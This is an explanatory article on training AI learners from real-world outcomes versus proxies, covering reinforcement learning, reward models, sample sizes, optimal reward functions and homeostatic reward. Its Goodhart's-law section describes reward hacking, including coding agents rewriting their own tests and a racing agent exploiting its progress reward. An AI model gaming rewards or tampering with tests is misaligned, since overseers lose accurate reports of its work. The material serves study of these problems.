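# Training artificial learners on real-world outcomes

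## What an outcome signal is and why learners are usually trained on something else

An artificial learner is a computer program whose behaviour changes in response to feedback. Training it on real-world outcomes means basing that feedback on measurements of what its actions led to. For example, a robot's score can depend on whether the cup ended up on the shelf, and a forecasting program's score on whether the event happened. The main alternative is to have people or other software judge the program's work as soon as it appears. Most training relies on these judgments or another substitute for the outcome, because the results designers care about tend to arrive late and cost a lot to observe.

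An *outcome* is the real-world result that a learner's designers care about. An *outcome signal* is a measurement that the designers take after the consequences have occurred and turn into feedback for the learner. A *proxy* is a quantity they use in place of the outcome because it is cheaper, quicker or easier to observe. A measurement can be both an outcome signal and a proxy, since even a late and careful measurement may miss part of what the designers wanted.

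Suppose a program teaches percentages to twelve-year-olds, and its designers want pupils to be able to judge whether a real discount or loan is a good deal. They could ask each pupil to rate the lesson out of five as it ends, wait three months for the school exam, or come back after a year with a phone bill that contains a mistake and see whether the pupil finds it. The rating is a proxy and is easy to collect after every lesson. The exam mark is an outcome signal, though a pupil can pass and still be unable to work out a discount in a shop. The phone bill test comes closest to the outcome the designers want, but it is by far the hardest to carry out.

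### Learning from reward

Whichever score the designers choose, they usually use reinforcement learning to improve the tutor's teaching. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, and those followed by higher reward become more likely. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Given what the tutor knows about a pupil, the policy assigns a probability to each thing the tutor might do next. The *reward function* turns what the designers observe into a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *expected reward*, which is the average reward the policy would earn over all the situations it might meet, weighted by how likely each situation is.

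Suppose the tutor opens 60% of its lessons with a worked example and 40% with a puzzle, and the worked examples earn an average reward of 0.5 and the puzzles 0.7. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. If training shifts the policy to an even split, the expected reward rises to 0.60. The tutor learns by trying both openings, comparing each reward with its running average, and shifting probability towards whichever did better, without a list of correct moves to copy. A real system improves in the same way, but it adjusts billions of numbers instead of a single percentage.

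The update in this procedure depends only on the reward, not on the outcome itself, and people decide how to compute the reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) traces the rewards behind several famous successes back to such decisions. Even Go required one, though its reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Different sets of rules for Go give different winners in rare positions, so AlphaGo's developers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply.

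Late rewards create a second difficulty, called *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier actions caused a later result. The tutor gives forty lessons and gets back one exam mark. In the simplest form of the method, a pass makes everything the tutor did in those three months a little more likely, including the muddled lessons, and the effects of useless habits average out only over many pupils. Designers can add a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. If the estimate rises sharply after the lesson on discounts, the tutor can credit that lesson at once, though the credit is only as accurate as the estimate.

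*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the standard objective for rewards spread over time. The learner maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With one lesson a day and γ at 0.99, an exam 90 days away counts for about 40% of its full value, and the phone bill a year away for less than 3%. Setting γ to 1 gives the phone bill its full weight, but everything else that happened to the pupil that year then counts in full too.

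Mathewson recounts that when OpenAI trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota, the developers normally gave points for intermediate achievements that they believed led to winning. When they tried rewarding only the win or the loss, training went about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. This is a strong practical reason to use proxies even when the outcome is easy to observe.

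### Ratings, checks and measurements

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn first from huge amounts of text and then from feedback. Some of that feedback still comes from human raters, who see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, and use it to score far more new answers than people could rate. Usually, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer, with a one-point lead corresponding to about 73%. Training also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

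In the standard version of this set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one request and one answer, and the whole answer gets a single reward. That reward doesn't depend on what the user later does with the answer, just as a rating given to a tutor at the end of a lesson doesn't reflect what the student does afterwards.

Developers still use human ratings. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical report published with the model) lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's paid workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes human-preference data among the materials for the later stages of training.

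An automatic check replaces the reward model with ordinary software. Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The right answer is 77, so a response that ends in 77 earns 1 and any other earns 0. For code, the check usually consists of *unit tests*, which run the program on inputs with known correct results. Training samples many answers to many questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a check returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost, and engineers can see exactly what they are pushing the model towards.

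From late 2024 onwards, automatic checks drove the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist versions of a model, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merging them into one. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 combines nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.

Most real work has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, treats this as the central problem for automatic checks. One response is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Another language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the grades are combined into one reward. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the grader.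 For the tutor, a check could confirm that 15% of 80 came out as 12, and a rubric could confirm that the explanation included a diagram, but both would assess the lesson and not its effect on the pupil.

The researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want general agents to learn from measurements of what happens after they act. In language-model training, these measurements come mainly from products with many users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, describes turning users' responses to the assistant's work into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious approach at a chat service. The service's developers trained models on real usage to predict users' behaviour, but used the predictions only as a supplementary reward. Preference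 data stayed primary because the user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering.

### From outcome to update

An exam measures the pupil's competence (the outcome) and gives a mark (the measurement). The mark is converted into a number (the reward), which is then used to change the tutor's policy (the update). Any of these steps can fail.

The most obvious problem is delay, which limits how often a learner can be trained. An exam every three months allows four rounds of training a year, while a five-hour cycle allows about 1,750. Delay also makes the data out of date. By the time the marks come in, the designers will probably have changed the tutor, so the marks will reflect lessons that the current version would not give. Jackson and colleagues value their short cycle partly because the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data.

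Designers have to make choices when they turn a measurement into a reward. For example, some of a tutor's pupils may leave before the exam. If the designers exclude these pupils from the data, a tutor that drives away struggling pupils can have a high pass rate. If the designers count them as failures, they penalize the tutor even when a pupil left because the family moved house.

The cause of an outcome can also be hard to identify. A pupil may pass an exam because of a good schoolteacher, a patient older sister or easy questions. The standard remedy is to assign pupils at random to two versions of the tutor, so that teachers and sisters help both groups about equally. This removes the bias, but chance differences between the groups remain, and they are usually larger than the effect of a small improvement.

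### How many trials a small improvement takes

Suppose that 50% of pupils pass with the current tutor and that a new version would raise this to 52%. How many pupils must sit the exam before the designers can tell the two apart? The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if the versions were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. The second means that if the two-point improvement is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The number of pupils needed for each version is then approximately

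n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ (0.52 − 0.50)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two standards. The middle term, 0.4996, measures how much single results vary by chance, and the last term, 0.0004, is the square of the improvement. The answer is about 9,800 pupils for each version, or 19,600 in all.

The number of pupils needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many pupils. A one-point gain takes about 39,000 pupils per version, while a ten-point gain takes fewer than 400. The designers can reduce these numbers somewhat by recording each pupil's full mark, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

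Training does not have to meet this standard at every step. A learner can follow weak evidence, because thousands of small changes in roughly the right direction add up. But that evidence contains no more information than the trials behind it, and a learner that is already good improves mostly by small gains. Even with a large stream of fresh data, Jackson and colleagues report that their objective is noisy and needs large batches before progress shows.

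Quick feedback is easier to collect at this scale. A program can check 19,600 sums in minutes, and a popular app could collect that many lesson ratings in a day. Collecting that many exam marks would take three months and the cooperation of many schools. Handing out 19,600 phone bills one year after the lessons would be a large research project, and it would settle only one comparison between two versions of the tutor.

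### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Feedback that is easy to collect is subject to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies how this happens in artificial learners when increasing an imperfect proxy improves true performance up to a critical point, then makes it worse. Past that point, the learner is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that does not bring about the intended outcome.

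*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how a proxy reward can diverge from the true objective during training. Early on, a higher score tends to go with higher quality. Later, the learner produces kinds of answers that were rare when the engineers built the scoring system, and superficial features can dominate their scores. A tutor trained on ratings would probably follow the same pattern. At first, its ratings would rise because its explanations get clearer. Once clarity is hard to improve, praise and an easy last question would still raise its ratings, but they would take up time the pupil could spend on percentages.

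Researchers disagree somewhat about how far automatic checks avoid this problem. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in maths and code, and says this is why most developers in those areas don't use a learned reward model. Wang and colleagues are less confident, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess and a valid derivation the same score, and a coding agent with enough access can rewrite the tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds more ordinary faults, such as software that misreads a correct answer. Much seems to depend on what the learner can change. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 whatever the model does, but an agent can easily tamper with a test file in a folder it can edit.

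Shang and colleagues also show that a mismatch between the proxy and the true objective can help a learner improve. Learning favours answers that the learner already gives often, so a learner that starts out giving mediocre answers can stay stuck near them for a very long time if they earn fair partial credit. A proxy that gives those answers lower scores can help it move past them. The proof covers a much simplified learner, but their experiments with partly correct answers support the same conclusion. Credit for intermediate achievements sped up training in Dota, but whether such credit helps depends partly on what the learner does before training begins.

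Measuring real events offers only partial protection. Sony AI trained a program to race in Gran Turismo by rewarding progress around the track. Mathewson reports that when the program was behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect its reward without risking a collision, until the developers added a reward for overtaking. The measurements of progress were accurate, but progress was not the same as winning. A tutor that learns from exam marks could similarly drill the question types that come up every year. The phone bill would reveal the drilling, but not until nine months after the exam.

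## Simulated evolution: why the best reward is not fitness itself

A simulation holds a complete record of what happened in it, so designers can measure an outcome exactly and without extra effort. They can therefore test whether a learner does best when its reward is simply the outcome they want, which real systems rarely allow. Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that it often doesn't, and that a learner can achieve more of the outcome when its reward also covers other things.

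In biology, *fitness* is reproductive success, but in a simulation it is a score, such as the number of meals eaten, that the program uses to compare whole lifetimes. The agent (the simulated creature) learns from its rewards during its lifetime, and selection on fitness then determines which reward functions carry over to the next generation.

### Creatures that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated evolution and learning in one program. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, which are programs that turn a list of numbers into an output by weighting and adding them. The *action network* chose a move based on what the agent could see. The *evaluation network* used the same information to rate how good the situation was with a single number.

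The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, so it worked as a set of inborn goals, while the action network learned. If the evaluation rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. The programmers never specified that plants were good. An agent whose evaluation network rated being near carnivores highly would tend to die young and leave few copies of that network.

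The population thrived for a long time but eventually died out. Before it did, Ackley and Littman saw signs of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn gradually becomes inborn.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, ending a trial when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for those that only learned, 837 for those that only evolved, and 864 for agents that wandered at random. Learning therefore accounted for most of the combination's advantage over wandering. The short trials probably gave selection little time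 to improve the inherited goals.

### The optimal reward function

Ackley and Littman showed that evolution could supply a learner's goals, but they had no general definition of a good goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further the next year, when Jonathan Sorg joined the group. They define the optimal reward function as

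r\* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where w ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩

The formula defines the optimal reward function r\* as the candidate in a set R that gives the agent the highest average fitness. Each trial of a candidate r draws an environment w at random from P, the distribution of environments in which the agent may have to live. The agent A spends a whole life there, learning from r, and the fitness function F scores h, the full record of that life. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average of these scores over many environments.

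One member of R is the *fitness-based reward*, which rewards the agent for each gain in fitness as it happens. If fitness is the number of children, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times, so a lifetime's rewards add up to the lifetime's fitness. Because r\* is the member of R with the highest expected fitness, its expected fitness is at least as high as that of the fitness-based reward.

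That argument is almost trivial, and its guarantee is weak because r\* may only tie with the fitness-based reward on average and may do worse in a particular environment. The argument also assumes that the search finds the best candidate. Experiments are needed to show whether any reward beats the fitness-based one by a useful margin.

### Food in boxes

The main experiment takes place on a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, giving six possible layouts, and the layout stays fixed for an agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. An opened box is half-open for one step, then fully open. The agent can get the food only while the box is half-open, because the food is prey that escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and a closed box contains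 food again. Each meal adds one point of fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, and it is hungry the rest of the time.

The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. After every step, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

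Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it acts at random to keep trying alternatives.

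Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.1 and the first meal earns a reward of 0.5. The entry for that step rises to 0.05. On the second meal, the entry for the step before it rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.005. The step before that gains nothing until the third meal. Credit for a meal moves back one step at a time, and the agent gets no credit at all until it has eaten by accident. A reward for opening boxes gives the agent something to learn from much sooner.

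Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and on the state of the boxes, which gives seven possible situations, each with a reward between −1 and 1. They tried 54,000 combinations of these rewards, simulating many lives with each, and reported fitness averaged over 200 sampled environments. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so it could not gain fitness in the first half. The table gives the best reward function for each condition and the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

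| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
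| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is available throughout life, the best function gives a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open, which happens only when the agent has just opened it. When food is available only in the second half of life, the reward for that state is −0.01, compared with the usual −0.05. Opening a box is still attractive because a reward's effect depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

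The agent therefore spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes. By the time food arrives at step 10,000, it knows where the boxes are and how to get from one to the other, and its fitness climbs at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent with the fitness-based reward only then starts to learn that boxes are worth opening.

The best reward functions also give a higher reward for a meal that leaves both boxes open. This encourages the agent to run back and forth between the boxes, which gets it more food because the trip is shorter on average than the ten steps or so an open box takes to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

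In all six layouts, food came from boxes, and the best reward function reflected this. It could not encode where the boxes were, since that varied, so each agent had to learn their locations for itself. The play helped because the rules of the simulated world stayed the same. If food had later appeared somewhere other than in boxes, the same reward would have wasted the agent's time.

The size of the extra reward matters too. Some functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best function did, but those agents spent too little time eating. The 2009 paper has a clearer example, in which an agent must drink before it can eat, and only eating adds to fitness. Of 3,240 reward functions, all those that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was thirsty than if it was not. Some functions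 rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent seldom ate. This is a familiar kind of reward hacking, and the search avoided it only because it scored every candidate by meals eaten.

### Rewarding what the agent has not tried lately

In the boxes experiment, the extra rewards depended on objects in the world, but a second experiment by Singh and colleagues used a reward that depended on the agent's own history. The world was a 3 by 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent could see the worm only when standing on it. Once the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

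This agent planned with a model of the world instead of using Q-learning. It built the model by counting what had followed each action in each situation, then chose the best course according to the model. The weakness was that the model used only the agent's current observation, so it kept no record of which corridors the agent had just found empty and went on predicting food in places where the agent had eaten before.

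The candidate reward functions had two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. In the best function, β₁ was 0.147 and β₂ was 0.989, so most of the weight went to actions the agent had not taken recently.

Over lives of 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate an average of 408.7 worms, compared with 60.5 for agents that moved at random and 1.1 for agents with the fitness-based reward. The fitness-based agents did so badly because their model was wrong, and they kept returning to an empty spot where it predicted food. Agents that moved at random did better because they left the corridor. The reward for neglected actions made the agent search the corridors systematically, and the agent needed it for its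 whole life because the worm kept moving.

Psychologists call behaviour *intrinsically motivated* when an animal does it for its own sake, as when a monkey works for hours at a mechanical puzzle with no food on offer. Singh and colleagues argue that their results show no sharp line between this and *extrinsic* motivation, such as working for food. The search keeps both kinds of reward because they raise fitness, though some do so less directly than others, and even eating only predicts reproductive success.

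### Why the agent has to be limited

Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), restates the framework for engineers. The designer has a reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and the agent has another, from which it learns or plans. In standard practice the two are the same. Sorg argues that separating them helps only when the agent is *bounded*, meaning that something prevents it from finding the behaviour that maximises its reward. An unbounded agent given the designer's reward already does as well as possible, so no other reward can improve its behaviour.

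Sorg tested this in the corridor world, but let the agent see the worm, which was never more than eight planning steps away. He gave agents planning depths from 0 to 9 and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0, the agent acted at random whatever the reward, and from depth 8 upwards, the designer's reward was optimal. At the depths in between, a different reward helped, and sometimes it made up for two missing steps of planning. If an agent plans three steps ahead and stands six steps from the worm, none of its plans reach the worm, so the designer's reward rates every move equally. A reward for neglected actions at least keeps it searching.

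The better reward makes up for only part of the limitation. With the worm hidden again, Sorg compared these agents with one that kept track of which corridors it had checked. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the limited agent with the best reward. Better memory helped more than a better reward, though it also takes more computation.

A reward that suits a limited agent can look perverse. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn, because the agent had to carry a worm past barriers without eating it. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave the agent a high reward for eating worms and penalised it for eating fish, since it would not live long enough to make up for the time spent learning to fish. From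 26,000 steps, the best reward function favoured eating fish over eating worms. With the designer's own reward, the agent did well by fishing only when its life was at least about 40,000 steps long.

The fish example supports searching over rewards, but it also shows that a reward found for one lifespan may not suit a longer one. If a designer found the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps and then let the agent run for 50,000, the agent would presumably still eat worms and avoid fish.

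Some rewards did transfer. Sorg gave another agent a penalty for entering places where its model made bad predictions. He tuned the rewards in one small world, where the agent lost its bearings in a dark room, then used them in a second, where a fan blew it off course. There the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, close to the 0.081 it ate with rewards tuned for that world and well above the 0.034 it ate with the designer's reward. The penalty probably carried over because it described a weakness of the agent, which was the same in both worlds.

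Engineers often add bonuses to a reward using *potential-based shaping*, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a bonus speeds up learning, but its effect wears off. If food appears only in the second half of life, the effect of a bonus for opening boxes could fade before the habit becomes useful. The problem is worse in the corridors with the hidden worm, where the agent gets stuck by following the plan that is best under its faulty model.

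Rewarding fitness directly would be enough for an agent with a very long life, an unchanging world, observations that reveal everything relevant and a learning method that reliably converges on the best policy. Singh and colleagues add that even then, a reward that speeds up learning can do better, because fitness counts the whole life, including the early part when the agent still acts poorly. They also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise their number of descendants, while a taste for food and sex helps people who lack that understanding.

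### What the search costs

All these results depend on an outer search that measures fitness over whole lifetimes. At 200 lives for each of the 54,000 candidates, the boxes experiment would need 10.8 million lives, or 216 billion steps in the condition where each life lasts 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues also tried several settings of α and ε for each candidate, which multiplies the total. A computer can do this for a 36-square grid, but *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that this kind of near-exhaustive search is very time-consuming.

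Evolution can reduce the computing needed for the search. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs and breeds new ones from the most successful. Each program computed a reward, and its score was the fitness of the agents that learned from it. In the food-and-water world, the evolved rewards did somewhat better than the best from the exhaustive search, partly because they were not restricted to a fixed grid of values. Adding irrelevant random inputs slowed progress relatively little. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) later applied evolution to rewards in the video game Pong, where the agent faces an opponent. Sorg's thesis also includes a method that adjusts the reward during a single life, using computation proportional to that of the agent's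 own planning. The method still needs to observe the designer's reward throughout.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, drop the outer search altogether. They point out that searching in a population has another problem, because what counts as fit changes as the other agents learn. They reward each agent directly for the number of copies of its genes in living agents. If an agent has 32 genes and shares 16 with a relative, that relative adds 0.5 to the agent's reward at every step, and the agent itself adds 1. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies that will exist afterwards, with later copies discounted.

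In a world where agents gathered food, fought and reproduced, they first learned to attack everyone, then to gather enough food to reproduce, and then to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food. Families trained this way drove families trained by a standard evolutionary method to extinction.

Abrantes and colleagues use fitness itself as the reward, but this is compatible with Singh's framework. They claim only that their reward always points in the direction of fitness, not that it is the best reward for a given learner. They used a denser version, with more frequent feedback, to produce the history of four stages, which suggests that the plain version was hard to learn from. The reward also requires a complete count of every gene in the world, which they write is "given by God" and so possible only in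 a simulation. Real genes have no such count, so they can only produce rewards based on what a body can detect.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) uses a simpler reward of the same kind. Each agent receives its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by the share of genes they have in common. In a game where helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, agents learned to help when the shared fraction times b was greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. However, the payoffs arrived immediately after each move, so the experiment left out the long delay between behaviour and reproduction. The paper lists rewards for longevity and reproduction among its plans for future work.

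Designers of real systems seldom have either the complete count or the millions of lifetimes. For the percentages tutor, one "lifetime" would run from a pupil's first lesson to the phone bill a year after the last one, and a search as large as the boxes experiment would need 10.8 million pupils. With a few thousand pupils, the designers might compare two or three reward functions, perhaps one that rewards only exam marks and another that also rewards checking a real receipt. They would have to think of rewarding the receipt check themselves, and unless its effect was large, they could not tell from the phone bills whether it had helped.

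## Genes and bodies: how evolution rewards what it cannot measure

No animal can sense its own reproductive success. Most of its descendants arrive long after the behaviour that made them possible, and many after its death, so it cannot learn from their number. But it can sense an empty stomach, a burn or a sweet taste. Over many generations, animals that ate when hungry and pulled away from fire left more offspring than those that did not, and their descendants inherited nervous systems in which food is rewarding and burns hurt. Natural selection therefore acts like the outer search in the optimal reward framework.

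Many of the things an animal can sense are quantities that its body must hold steady, such as temperature, water and blood sugar. Physiologists call this regulation *homeostasis*. The *set point* is the value to which the body tends to return. Hunger signals a shortage of energy and thirst a shortage of water, and both shortages affected whether an animal's ancestors lived to reproduce.

### Reward as a fall in drive

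In the 1940s and 1950s, the leading theory of motivation in psychology was Clark Hull's, which held that animals learn whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the idea a mathematical form and joined it to reinforcement learning. Their model describes the body by a list of regulated quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, with set points h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The *drive* D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

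D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the current state of the body, K is the change that the event makes to it, and n and m are constants that set the shape of the drive. If n is 4, m is 2 and the animal lacks only energy, the drive is the square of the energy shortfall. An animal 5 units short has a drive of 25, and a meal of 2 units lowers it to 9, for a reward of 16. The same meal gives a reward of only 4 to an animal 2 units short. An animal already at its set point would overshoot by 2, so its reward would be −4.

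Under the formula, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal that is 5 units short of energy is also 4 units short of water, the reward for the meal falls from 16 to about 11. Keramati and Gutkin point to real examples, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. Animals in the model also avoid risk. For the animal short only of energy, a guaranteed meal of 2 units is worth 16, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 12 on average. These effects depend on n being larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n and m were equal, a meal of 2 units would be worth 2 to both a starving animal and a slightly hungry one.

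An animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Keramati and Gutkin prove this, and rearranging the sum of rewards shows why:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The animal cannot change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it can raise the total only by shrinking the sum in square brackets, which is its discounted future drive. Without discounting, the total depends only on the drive at the start and the end. An animal that starts 3 units short and eats back to the set point in one step earns 9. If it first starves for a step until it is 5 units short, then eats back to the set point in the next, it earns −16 + 25, which is also 9. With γ at 0.9, the first route still earns 9 but the second earns only 6.5.

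Drive also changes long before an animal dies, so the animal can learn from those changes even though it can't learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that knew nothing about which states were dangerous. Each started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at each of 1,500 steps. A step outwards brought a small punishment, so the agents tended to turn back, and none got more than 61 units away. The result relies on small steps. Drive doesn't rise gradually as an animal nears a cliff, so animals probably need some innate fears as well.

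Animals can also learn to counter a change in their bodies before it happens. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always gave the same cue beforehand. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. An agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from normal temperature.

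### Taste as an early estimate

Food takes time to digest, so a reward based only on the state of the body would come too late for easy credit assignment. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food will help, and that the reward depends on this estimate. The state of the body still depends on what the food actually contains.

An older experiment, which their model reproduces, separated the effects of water in the mouth from those of water in the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched off the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach, through a tube, in the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased. The second group never learned to use it, although each peck would have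 given them just as much water. When animals received water by both routes, they stopped at the same total however the experimenters divided it. Learning therefore depended on water in the mouth, even though the total amount of water in the body determined when the animals stopped.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses this theory to explain why the dopamine response to salt depends on both its taste and the body's need for it. Dopamine is a brain chemical involved in learning from reward.

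This arrangement leads animals to work for saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweet taste makes the brain overestimate what it will do for the body. For very fatty, sugary or salty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward, whatever the body needs. With n at 4, m at 2 and T at 3, an animal at its set point earns −1 + 3 = 2 for eating one more unit, and the next unit earns nothing. In their simulation, agents offered such food settled above the set point and ate more in total.

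The brain can partly correct a bad estimate, since it can learn over many meals what a flavour does for the body. No such learning can correct for contraception. Sex is still pleasant and the sensations are accurate, but pregnancy doesn't follow. Nothing in the body compares the number of children with a set point, so the pleasure doesn't fade when no children come. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough for the reward to work. Some populations that can easily avoid pregnancy now have too few children to replace themselves.

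### Set points as the source of goals

In most reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, but a body with set points seems to supply its own. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to travel to reach food, even though the engineers did not reward movement.

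Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask where the set points come from. The usual answer is evolution, but evolution only works on things that already maintain and copy themselves. They conclude that goals begin with self-maintenance, in systems that use energy to rebuild the structure that lets them keep using it. On this view, an agent whose reward function comes from an engineer has goals that are not its own. They do not explain in detail how this process would produce goals in a brain. The origin of a goal may also matter little for behaviour, since a robot with a set point for its battery would head for the charger whoever chose the number.

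Hamidi and Deacon's more practical argument is that a drive works as a limit to respect, while a reward is a sum to maximise. Suppose a day of foraging brings 2 units of food and a 2% chance that a predator kills the animal, and the animal must keep its average daily risk to 1%. Its best plan is to forage on half of all days. If a penalty p on risk replaces the limit, a day's foraging is worth 2 − 0.02p. The animal should then forage every day if p is below 100 and never if p is above 100. At exactly 100, every plan ties, so no single penalty makes foraging on half the days the only best plan. A reward that depends on hunger can still come close in practice, because the animal forages when hungry and rests when full. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a model can include this kind of changing priority in its description of the situation, so their objection covers only strict limits on averages.

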